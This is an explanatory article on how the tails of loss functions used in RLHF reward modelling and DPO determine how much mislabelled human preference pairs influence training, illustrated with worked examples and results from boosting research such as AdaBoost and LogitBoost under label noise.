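# How the Tails of a Loss Function Shape What Noisy Human Preference Labels Teach a Model

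## What does a preference label do to a model in training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that use people's judgments to shape how a language model responds. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a prompt in any of the ways its training text might have, helpful or not. To steer it, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. These judgments take the place of rules that nobody has managed to write down, such as what makes a story engaging. Human judgments remain in demand. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though these companies had the strongest models available.

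Some preference labels are mistakes, and the harm they do depends partly on the loss function, the formula that turns each mismatch between model and label into a number. Training adjusts the model to reduce that number. Following one choice from the annotator's screen to the model's parameters shows how the loss function affects what the model learns.

### From the click to the update

Each data point is a preference pair, a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator marked as better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a second task, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so their choice marked the worse response. The researchers mostly let the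 workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Later projects collect more detail from annotators. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, three to five people judge each pair. Each chooses one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and writes a sentence or two of justification. Wang and colleagues then keep the three judgments that agree best and discard the pair if those differ by more than two points. Otherwise, they average the three and round the result, which reduces several judgments and their justifications to one score. Pairs that score zero stay in the published data but are not used to train the reward models.

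A reward model is trained on such pairs to give each response a score. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Training depends on the margin m, which is the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. If the annotator preferred a response that scores 1.2 over one that scores 2.7, the margin is −1.5. A negative margin means that the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label.

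To get from a margin to a loss, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged because the gap stays the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who wins.

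Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice, which gives the logistic loss:

$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

The slope of the loss curve at a pair's margin, m, scales the pair's effect on the update, and the size of that slope is the pair's pull. For the logistic loss, the pull is 1 − σ(m), the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected. The update raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's in proportion to the pull, which is 0.82 at a margin of −1.5 and 0.18 at a margin of +1.5.

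The label hasn't changed the language model yet, and it will do so only through the reward model. In the next stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty if the language model drifts too far from where it started.

### The same label without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the middle step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement learning stage just described, whose goal is high reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before preference training. A factor called beta sets the strength of the penalty. That problem has an exact solution. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each response y to a prompt x and multiplies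 it by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + (\text{a term that depends only on the prompt})$$

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The last term is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only differences between scores, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a margin that the language model itself supplies:

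$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

Here y_w is the response labelled better and y_l is the other. DPO puts this margin into the same logistic loss. Beta scales the difference in log-probability ratios to give the margin. If beta is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowered the other's by 5, the bracket is 10, the margin is 1 and the pull is 0.27. At the first step, the model is still identical to its reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a pull of one half. The pulls begin to differ only as training goes on.

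Rafailov and colleagues thought this weighting was important. When they removed it, so that every pair counted equally throughout training, the language model could degenerate. That is decent evidence that some weighting helps, but it doesn't show which part of the weighting matters, because removing it has two effects. Pairs the model orders wrongly lose their extra influence, and pairs it has already learned keep influencing training at full strength.

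### Why results about classifiers apply

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail how reward modelling sorts pairs of responses into two classes, as a spam filter does with emails. The input is an ordered pair, and the label is +1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is. The prediction is the first response's score minus the second's. The margin is this difference multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the pair is classified correctly and negative when it is not.

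The aim is to minimise the number of errors, but training cannot do this directly because an error count jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, which leaves no slope to follow. Classification research replaces the count with loss functions that have a slope, and several of these are now used in preference training. DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC the hinge loss, and IPO the squared loss. Tang and colleagues listed the exponential loss, used by the classic boosting algorithm AdaBoost, among those without a counterpart in preference training.

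Preference pairs differ from emails in that swapping the two responses flips the label. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* to prove that labelling errors that mostly favour one position, such as the first response, affect the average loss exactly as errors equally likely in both directions would. The proof assumes that the error rate depends only on the true label, so it does not cover cases where some pairs are harder to judge than others.

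Boosting was applied to preferences before language models of this kind existed. It builds an accurate predictor by combining many crude rules, giving more weight at each step to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) applied it to pairs of films and pairs of search results. Its algorithm, RankBoost, gives each pair a weight proportional to e^(−m), so the weight grows exponentially as the combined ranking gets the pair more wrong. *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost* (Rudin and Schapire, 2009) later proved that AdaBoost and RankBoost end up equally good at classification and at ranking items from two classes, at least on the training data.

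Freund and colleagues warned that guarantees about a classifier's performance on new data do not automatically carry over to ranking. Preference data are also sparse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models had played more than 26,000 matches each on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response is compared with only one other response, once. If that label is wrong, there are no other comparisons of the same response to offset it, so any correction has to come from labels on similar responses, through whatever features the network has learned to share between them.

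### The two tails

When the margin is very negative, the logistic loss is high and falls in almost a straight line, by about one unit for each unit the margin increases. The curve bends around a margin of zero. As the margin grows beyond that, the curve flattens and the loss approaches zero without ever reaching it.

The left tail of the loss curve is its shape at large negative margins, where the model's preference strongly contradicts the label, and the right tail is its shape at large positive margins, where the two already agree. A label's pull on the model is the steepness of the curve at that margin. For the logistic curve, the pull levels off just below 1 in the left tail and fades towards zero in the right tail.

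The common losses are similar near zero, because they must all slope downwards there for the model to learn the right order, but they differ in the tails. In the left tail, the exponential loss keeps getting steeper, while the Savage loss, which was designed to handle outliers, flattens out, so a label that strongly contradicts the model's scores hardly changes the model.

### Three things that go by the name of noise

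The best left tail depends on why a label and a model disagree, and "noise" is a poor explanation because it can refer to at least three different events.

An annotator can misread a response or hit the wrong button, and so choose the one they would have rejected on careful reading. The result is a flipped label. These slips can happen even when one response is much better than the other, but in the Bradley-Terry model the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the score gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This seems reasonable, since their annotators judged video clips of a second or two, usually within five seconds. At a score gap of 5, the worse option has a 0.7% chance of being chosen under the plain model and a 5.6% chance with the added assumption.

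A second source of noise is the near tie. When two responses are about equally good and the annotator must pick a winner, the choice is close to a coin toss. *SoliReward* (2025), a work on reward models for generated video, attributes much of the noise in pairwise labels to forced tie-breaking. Such pairs can make up a large share of a dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that most pairs in HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset, contain responses with similar ratings. Neither label is a mistake in a near tie, and the Bradley-Terry model handles this kind of noise best because it assigns even odds when scores are equal. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, models the two sources of noise separately, with one setting for randomness that fades as the gap between the options grows and another for outright flips.

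Labels also differ because people have lasting differences in what they prefer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response gives 356 words of considerations and the other is 53 words long. Some readers prefer the long answer and others the short one, and presumably they would choose the same way tomorrow. A pair like this is contested, meaning that careful annotators disagree about it and no single label is correct for all of them. The paper attributes most of the disagreement in the two datasets it studied to differences of this sort, and only a minority to error.

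*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) draws on survey research in which the same people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some annotators may have no preference on a value-laden question and choose a response only because the task requires it. Their labels look like near ties in the data, even when the two responses are nothing alike.

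### What one label leaves out

Most preference datasets hold a single label per pair, either because only one person judged it or because someone merged the votes. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments for every pair, but keeps only one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Whose Gold?* (2026) set out to compare groups of annotators but had to drop two well-known datasets, because one had a single participant per conversation and the other included only merged scores.

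Suppose 70% of labels on some type of pair favour response A. Everyone might find A slightly better and choose with some randomness, everyone might clearly prefer A but three in ten hit the wrong button, or seven in ten people might firmly prefer A while the other three firmly prefer B. The average loss depends only on the 70%, so it is the same in all three cases, and the logistic loss reaches its minimum at the same margin, about 0.85. Recruiting more people does not distinguish the cases if each person answers only once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) builds on a proof that one comparison per person can fail to reveal which option is best on average, however many people take part. Asking the same person again helps, but few datasets include repeated answers.

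When the margin is strongly negative, everything the model has learned from the other pairs points against the label. Either the model has something to learn or the label is bad. The plain Bradley-Terry model leads to the first reading, with a pull of 0.99 at a margin of −5. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the pull at that margin drops to 0.11 because an annotator's slip is now the more likely explanation. This modest assumption reverses the left tail, so the pull shrinks as the margin becomes more negative. Whether a label should count for more or less when the model disagrees with it therefore depends on how often annotators are assumed to make mistakes.

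## How hard does one wrong label pull under each loss?

The choice of loss function determines in advance how much a label counts when the model disagrees with it. The exponential, logistic, hinge, squared, Savage and sigmoid losses show how widely this can vary. The sigmoid loss is a smoothed version of the error count, approaching 1 for pairs that the model orders wrongly and 0 for pairs it orders correctly.

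### The formulas and their slopes

Four of the formulas are easier to read in terms of p = σ(m), the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice.

| Loss | Formula | In terms of p | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | $(1-p)/p$ | $(1-p)/p$ |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | $-\log p$ | $1-p$ |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | | 1 below a margin of 1, then 0 |
| Squared | $(m-1)^2$ | | $2\lvert m-1\rvert$ |
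| Savage | $1/(1+e^{m})^2$ | $(1-p)^2$ | $2p(1-p)^2$ |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{m})$ | $1-p$ | $p(1-p)$ |

The slope of p is p(1 − p), which is largest at a margin of zero and shrinks toward zero in both directions. The sigmoid loss is 1 − p, so its pull is also p(1 − p). The logistic loss is −log p, so its pull is that slope divided by p, or 1 − p. The two left tails differ because of this division. When p is tiny, the sigmoid curve is nearly flat, but the logarithm is steep enough to make up for it, so the pull of the logistic loss stays close to 1.

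The Savage loss is the square of the gap between p and 1. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos derived it in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* from the statistician L. J. Savage's work on rewarding forecasters for accurate probabilities. Their formula has e^(2m) where Tang and colleagues have e^m, so their curve has the same shape but half the width. The numbers here use the e^m form.

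| Pull at a margin of | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 54.6 | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 (backwards) | 6 (backwards) |
| Savage | 0.035 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |
| Sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.018 |

The squared loss is lowest at a margin of 1. Beyond that point it pulls backwards, reducing the model's agreement with the label.

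At a margin of −4, a single label pulls about 3,000 times as hard under the exponential loss as under the sigmoid loss. This ratio overstates the difference because it depends on how each loss is scaled. Doubling a loss doubles its pull everywhere, but halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, cancels the change. The learning rate can't change the balance between pairs in the same dataset, so a fairer comparison is the share of the total pull that comes from wrong labels under each loss.

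### Ninety-five correct pairs and five flipped ones

Suppose a reward model scores the better response 2 points above the other in each of 100 pairs. The 95 pairs with correct labels have a margin of +2, and the five with flipped labels have a margin of −2.

Under the exponential loss, the five flipped pairs have a combined pull of 36.9, compared with 12.9 for the 95 correct pairs. The flipped pairs make up 5% of the data but supply 74% of the pull. Under the logistic loss, the totals are 4.4 and 11.3, so the flipped pairs supply 28%. Under the sigmoid loss, a pair at −2 pulls as hard as a pair at +2, so the flipped pairs supply 5%.

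These shares describe the weights in the next update, but the damage also depends on what the flipped pairs have in common, because each pair pulls on the model through the features of its two responses. Five unrelated errors pull in different directions and may partly cancel, while five errors by annotators who skimmed the text and picked the longer answer all pull the model toward longer answers.

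Sypherd, Stromberg and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothly Giving up*, study a family of losses that contains all three. Their alpha-loss is the exponential loss when α is 1/2, the logistic loss when α is 1 and the sigmoid loss when α is infinite. Its pull is

$$(1-p)\,p^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

The exponent on p determines the left tail. As p approaches zero, the pull grows without limit if the exponent is negative, levels off if it is zero, and fades if it is positive. Sypherd and colleagues call this fading "giving up" on a training example. In the 95/5 example, each flipped pair pulls e^(2/α) times as hard as each correct one, which is 54.6 times for the exponential loss, 7.4 times for the logistic loss and 1 for the sigmoid loss. Setting α to 2, which falls between the logistic and sigmoid losses, gives a factor of 2.7, and the flipped pairs then account for 12.5% of the total pull.

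### Why the hinge loss does so badly

Under the hinge loss, the five flipped pairs supply all of the pull because of the loss's right tail. A pair stops contributing once its margin passes 1, and all 95 correct pairs are at 2. The left tail doesn't explain the result, because it is a straight line much like that of the logistic loss. A flipped pair at −2 has a pull of 1 under the hinge loss and 0.88 under the logistic loss.

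This can correct itself if the flipped and correct pairs share features. The flipped pairs then lower the margins of the correct pairs until some fall below 1. Each correct pair below 1 pulls as hard as a flipped one, and correct pairs far outnumber flipped ones. But a flipped pair may also have a feature of its own, such as an unusual phrase in one response. The model can then fit the wrong label through that feature without bringing any correct pair's margin below 1, so no correct pair pulls against the change.

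The logistic loss has a milder form of the same problem. If the margins grow from ±2 to ±4, the combined pull of the flipped pairs barely changes, from 4.4 to 4.9, while the combined pull of the correct pairs drops from 11.3 to 1.7. The flipped pairs' share of the total pull rises from 28% to 74%, almost entirely because of the right tail.

| Share of the pull from 5 flipped pairs in 100 | All margins 0 | Correct +2, flipped −2 | Correct +4, flipped −4 | Correct +2, flipped −4 |
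|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5% | 74% | 99% | 96% |
| Logistic | 5% | 28% | 74% | 30% |
| Hinge | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Squared | 5% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Savage | 5% | 28% | 74% | 7% |
| Sigmoid | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

The table makes the squared loss look better than it is. Its flipped pairs have a low share only because the correct pairs also pull hard. At margins above 1, the correct pairs pull the margin back down, so where pairs share features, both groups make the model less sure of the right order.

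### Where the Savage loss departs from the logistic

The Savage loss gives the flipped pairs 28% of the pull, the same share as the logistic loss, even though its purpose is to limit the effect of outliers. The Savage pull is the logistic pull multiplied by 2p(1 − p), which has the same value at m and at −m. When the correct and flipped pairs have mirrored margins, this factor shrinks both groups' pulls equally and leaves their shares unchanged.

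The total pull does shrink. At ±4, it is 0.23 under the Savage loss and 6.6 under the logistic loss, so with a fixed learning rate the Savage loss would hardly change the model at that point. Adam, a popular optimiser for language models, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, which removes much of that difference.

In real data, the margins of correct and flipped pairs need not be equal and opposite. If the correct pairs stay at +2 and the flipped pairs are at −4, the flipped pairs' share of the total pull is 30% under the logistic loss and 7% under the Savage loss. At −6, the shares are 31% and 1%. The order reverses closer to zero, and at −1 the shares are 24% under the logistic loss and 38% under the Savage loss, because the Savage pull peaks at a margin of about −0.7.

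The Savage loss helps when the model's scores strongly disagree with a flipped label, but it does some harm when they disagree only slightly. Labeling mistakes on obvious pairs should end up with large negative margins once the model has learned the right order. Wrong choices between responses of nearly equal quality should keep margins near zero, where the Savage loss offers no protection.

### The margins have to spread first

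When DPO starts, every margin is zero and the flipped pairs supply 5% of the total pull under all six losses. The tails affect that share only as the margins move apart.

At margins of ±0.5, the flipped pairs supply 12.5% of the pull under the exponential loss, 8% under the logistic and still 5% under the hinge. They supply more than half once the margins pass about ±1.5 under the exponential loss and ±2.9 under the logistic. Under the hinge loss, their share jumps from 5% to 100% when the correct pairs' margins pass 1.

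In DPO, beta affects how soon this happens. A margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the two log-probability ratios when beta is 0.1, and 200 when beta is 0.01. A low beta can therefore keep much of the training in the region where the choice of loss makes little difference to the flipped share.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested how far a model's margins separate wrong labels from right ones. They used about 20,000 preference pairs, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and a beta of 0.01. They reversed 10% to 30% of the labels at random and flagged labels that the model's margins contradicted strongly, relative to the typical spread of the margins. After one pass through the data, 17% to 42% of the flagged labels were ones they had reversed. After a second pass, 24% to 50% were. If they had flagged labels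 at random, 10% to 30% would have been reversed ones.

Flipped pairs do seem to drift into the left tail during training, but many correctly labelled pairs are there too. The two groups are much harder to tell apart in this experiment than in the worked example, where they sit at +2 and −2. A loss whose gradient fades in the left tail would have reduced the pull of many correct labels along with the wrong ones.

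Luo and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary DPO on the same corrupted data and compared its responses with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. The model trained on corrupted data had a win rate of 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Flipped labels clearly do harm under the logistic loss, but the left tail may cause only part of that harm. Flipping 30% of the labels also leaves fewer correct ones to learn from, and wrong labels then have 30% of the pull at the first step under any loss.

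### Influence functions and three kinds of left tail

Statisticians measure sensitivity to bad data with an influence function. The idea is to fit a model to clean data, mix in a tiny fraction of bad examples, refit it, and divide the change in its parameters by that fraction.

As a bad example becomes more extreme, it can pull some averages further while its effect on others stays the same. The mean of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 is 6. Adding 600 raises the mean to 105, and adding 6,000 raises it to 1,005. The median rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases. If we discarded values far from the rest, the added value would have no effect.

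Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, applied this to flipped preference labels. They considered a model trained on clean data, let its score for the response that the flipped label rejects grow without limit, and worked out what happens to the label's influence. The influence depends on the pull and on how strongly the pair's margin responds to changes in the parameters. If that response stays within limits, the left tail of the loss decides the outcome, and the six losses fall into three groups:

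- **Unbounded:** the exponential and squared losses. The more firmly the model contradicts a label, the more influence the label has, with no ceiling.
- **Bounded:** the logistic and hinge losses. The influence levels off at a value above zero.
- **Redescending:** the Savage and sigmoid losses. The influence falls back towards zero.

Fujisawa and colleagues proved that DPO and four of its variants, including IPO, are not redescending. Three of those variants were designed to handle noisy labels. They bound a wrong label's influence, but that influence never fades to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues proposed a redescending alternative, Hölder-DPO, which multiplies DPO's pull by a power of p.

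The grouping describes only the far end of the left tail, so it can mislead about ordinary margins. The hinge and logistic losses both bound the pull of a single label, but the flipped pairs in the worked example supply 100% of the total pull under the hinge loss and 28% under the logistic loss. The squared loss sets no bound, but with the correct pairs at a margin of +2, flipped pairs supply a larger share of the pull than under the logistic loss only when their margins are below about −7.4. An influence function also assumes a vanishingly small fraction of bad labels. With 30% of labels flipped, the model's scores are less reliable, and so is any judgment about which labels look implausible.

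A redescending left tail also has a drawback, because it requires a non-convex loss, which is harder to optimise. The exponential, logistic, hinge and squared losses are all convex, so their slope never decreases as the margin grows. If a convex loss is falling as the margin rises towards zero, it must pull at least as hard on a pair at −4 as on a pair at −2, so it cannot be redescending. With a non-convex loss, training can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. Sypherd and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and ease of optimisation. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (Li and Bradic, 2015) links the accuracy of non-convex losses to how the gradient fades in the tail.

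Under the sigmoid loss, a model can get stuck in a mistake. A label's pull is 0.018 at a margin of −4, the same as at +4. If the model is firmly wrong about a pair and the annotator is right, the correct label pulls as weakly as a mistaken label would at the same margin. It can regain a noticeable pull only if labels on other pairs move the margin closer to zero.

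## What did boosting research find when labels were wrong?

Researchers saw the effect of the exponential loss's left tail in practice in the 1990s, through AdaBoost, the boosting algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced mid-decade. AdaBoost combines the votes of many crude rules, and each new rule concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. This works very well when those examples are merely hard, but when their labels are wrong, AdaBoost concentrates on the labeling errors.

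### Three rounds with one flipped label

Take ten points at positions 1 to 10 on a line. The true label is minus for points 1 to 5 and plus for points 6 to 10, but someone has flipped point 9 to minus. A crude rule can only cut the line in one place and call one side plus and the other minus. All points start with equal weights that add up to 1. AdaBoost then repeats three steps, which Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, set out in full:

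1. Find the rule with the smallest weighted error ε, the total weight of the points it gets wrong.
2. Give that rule a vote of ½ log((1 − ε)/ε), so that accurate rules count for more.
3. Multiply the weight of each point the rule got wrong by (1 − ε)/ε, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

| Round | Rule | Points it gets wrong | ε | Vote | Weight of point 9 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
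| 1 | plus above 5.5 | 9 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 2 | plus above 9.5 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 30% |
| 3 | plus below 8.5 | 1 to 5, 10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 19% |

The first rule is the correct one, and it matches every label except the flipped one, on point 9. AdaBoost then raises point 9's weight from a tenth of the total to half. In round 2 the correct rule therefore has a weighted error of 50%, no better than chance, so AdaBoost picks a rule that is wrong about points 6, 7 and 8 but matches the flipped label.

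After round 3, the votes at point 9 add up to 1.10 − 0.80 − 0.69 = −0.39, so the combined classifier labels it minus. The classifier now matches all ten labels, including the wrong one at point 9, and would misclassify any new point near 9. The weight of point 9 falls in rounds 2 and 3 only because the classifier is moving toward fitting that wrong label.

Friedman and colleagues proved that each update brings the latest rule's weighted error to exactly 50%, as it did after round 1. The next rule therefore has to be different.

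These weights are the slopes of the exponential loss. The margin m of a point is its label, +1 or −1, times the sum of the votes. A rule with vote a raises a point's margin by a if it gets the point right and lowers it by a if not. The factor (1 − ε)/ε in step 3 equals e^(2a). After rescaling, multiplying the weights of the points the rule gets wrong by e^(2a) is the same as multiplying those weights by e^a and the other weights by e^(−a). Over several rounds these factors multiply to e^(−m), the pull of the exponential loss. After round 1, point 9 has a margin of −1.10 and a pull of 3, while the other points have a margin of +1.10 and a pull of one third. The ratio of the pulls is 9, as in step 3.

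### The same loop on preference pairs

RankBoost, the 2003 algorithm for preferences, runs this loop with weights on pairs of items. A crude rule scores single items, for example by giving a film 1 if a certain critic liked it and 0 otherwise. The scores for any pair then match the recorded preference, reverse it, or tie.

Suppose the rule orders eight of twelve equally weighted pairs correctly, gets two wrong and ties on two. Its vote is ½ log(8/2), or 0.69. The weights of the eight correct pairs halve, those of the two wrong pairs double, and those of the tied pairs stay the same. The two wrong pairs go from 17% of the total weight to 40% in one round. If an annotator misread those two, the next rule will mostly reproduce the misreadings.

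In RankBoost, as in a reward model, the margin of a pair is the difference between the two items' total scores. The methods differ mainly in that RankBoost scores items by a vote among crude rules and uses the exponential loss, while a reward model uses a neural network and the logistic loss. The label noise experiments below used ordinary classifiers, so their results apply to preference pairs indirectly, through the shared loss.

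### Half the weight on a fifth of the data

The best-known test, Dietterich's *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (1999), compared AdaBoost with two other ways of combining decision trees, neither of which gives extra weight to difficult examples. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data. Randomization trains each tree on all the data but picks each split at random from the 20 best candidates.

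On 33 standard datasets without added noise, AdaBoost did significantly better than a single tree on 17 and never significantly worse. It beat bagging on eight, lost to it on one and tied on the rest. Dietterich then randomly changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in nine of the datasets and repeated the comparison.

| Labels changed | AdaBoost against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomization |
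|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 wins, 0 losses | 5 wins, 0 losses | 6 wins, 1 loss |
| 5% | 3 wins, 3 losses | 1 win, 5 losses | 2 wins, 3 losses |
| 10% | 2 wins, 3 losses | 1 win, 6 losses | 1 win, 5 losses |
| 20% | 3 wins, 6 losses | 0 wins, 6 losses | 0 wins, 5 losses |

AdaBoost beat bagging when the labels were correct, but making 5% of them wrong was enough to reverse that. When 20% were wrong, a single tree usually beat an ensemble of up to 100 boosted trees.

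Dietterich suspected that AdaBoost was putting more and more weight on the flipped examples, and checked this on a medical dataset with 560 flipped labels and 2,240 intact ones. The flipped examples were a fifth of the data but soon held half of the total weight, so each weighed about four times as much as an intact one on average. The individual trees that AdaBoost grew from these weights performed close to random guessing.

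The statistical test behind most of these counts gives too many false positives, as Dietterich warned, and the nine datasets were ones where the methods had already performed differently. The reversal is so complete that these two problems probably don't account for it. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of the loss function, because boosting and bagging differ in many other ways. For instance, each resample in bagging leaves out about 37% of the examples, including some of the mislabelled ones. Dietterich thought this might explain why bagging handled wrong labels so well, but did not test it.

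### How much the logistic loss helped

LogitBoost allows a cleaner comparison because it keeps AdaBoost's stepwise procedure but uses the logistic loss. Friedman and colleagues had shown that AdaBoost lowers the average exponential loss one rule at a time, which raised the question of why to use that loss. The exponential and logistic losses are minimized at the same class probabilities, and their curves almost coincide near a margin of zero once they are on the same scale.

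LogitBoost might be expected to be more robust to wrong labels than AdaBoost because the logistic loss caps the pull of examples in the left tail, as *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) explained. On clean data, switching to the logistic loss made little difference. With eight-leaf trees and 200 rounds, LogitBoost misclassified 3.3% of the test examples in a letter recognition task, and the standard version of AdaBoost misclassified 2.9%. On a satellite image dataset, the error rates were 8.8% for LogitBoost and 9.9% for AdaBoost.

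With flipped labels, LogitBoost did beat AdaBoost, at least on some problems. Freund generated 2,000 training examples with 20 random features each, where the true label depended only on the sum of the first five. With 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost got 11.5% of the true labels wrong and LogitBoost 7.1%. With 20% flipped, the figures were 15.6% and 11.2%. The logistic loss removed about 38% of AdaBoost's errors in the first case and 28% in the second, so most of them remained.

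The evidence from real data is harder to interpret. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Boosting Algorithms on Real Data Sets*, McDonald, Hand and Eckley deliberately mislabeled 20% of the examples in four datasets. LogitBoost had a lower test error than AdaBoost on three of them, by 3 to 9 percentage points, and the same error on a breast cancer dataset. But they stopped LogitBoost after at most 20 rounds and let AdaBoost run for up to 100. Stopping early also protects against fitting wrong labels, so part of the gain may not come from the loss. On the dataset with the largest gap, LogitBoost already had a lower error before they added any noise (12.4% against 18.5%), though the gap was smaller.

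There is reason to expect only a limited gain. In the ten-point example, switching to the logistic loss would not have changed point 9's share of the pull in the first round. If the algorithm sets a rule's vote to minimise the average loss, the points the rule gets right and the points it gets wrong pull equally hard at the minimum. Point 9 is the only wrong one, so it has half of the pull under either loss. The two losses divide the pull differently only when the wrong points have different margins, because the exponential loss then favours the most negative ones and the logistic loss treats them nearly alike.

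Freund tested AdaBoost and LogitBoost on an artificial dataset that Philip Long and Rocco Servedio had built for their proof that randomly flipped labels can defeat boosting with any convex loss. Each example has 21 features, and a simple majority vote of the features always gives the true label. In a quarter of the examples, all 21 features agree with the true label. In another quarter, only 11 agree, and they are always the same 11. In the remaining half, the hard examples, 11 also agree, but the combination varies from one example to the next. With 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost got 24.3% of the true labels wrong and LogitBoost 22.6%.

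Freund traced LogitBoost's failure to the flipped labels in the easier half of the examples. The model classifies the easier examples confidently, so those with flipped labels have large negative margins and each has a pull close to 1. Each hard example has a margin near zero and pulls weakly, and because the features that agree with the label vary between hard examples, they don't all pull in the same direction. LogitBoost misclassified about half of the hard examples, which accounts for nearly all of its error. It made these errors on the training data too, so it failed to find a good classifier that exists, and stopping earlier would not have fixed this.

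### Why AdaBoost seemed immune to overfitting

AdaBoost had a better record on clean data. Most learning methods overfit when they run too long, meaning they keep improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones. AdaBoost's test error often kept falling for many rounds after it had classified every training example correctly. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in a comment printed with the paper by Friedman and colleagues that AdaBoost "almost never overfits the data", and he said the evidence came from hundreds of datasets.

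Schapire, Freund and two colleagues offered an explanation in 1998. Divide a point's margin by the total of all the votes, so that it lies between −1 and 1. This normalised margin measures how lopsided the vote was. Once every training example is on the right side, further rounds can still make the votes more lopsided, and the 1998 theorem connects this to performance on new data. It holds for any threshold θ above zero. With high probability, the error rate on new examples is no more than the share of training examples whose normalised margin is θ or less, plus a penalty of the order of

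$$\frac{\sqrt{\log d \cdot \log N}}{\theta\sqrt{N}}$$

Here N is the number of training examples and d is the number of crude rules available. The number of rounds does not appear, so running more rounds does not necessarily hurt.

Some evidence counted against the margin explanation. Breiman, and separately Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans, built algorithms that maximised the smallest margin directly, and these tended not to have lower test errors. Freund and Schapire also conceded that their bound was too loose to be useful in practice, though they pointed out that the rival explanations had no bound.

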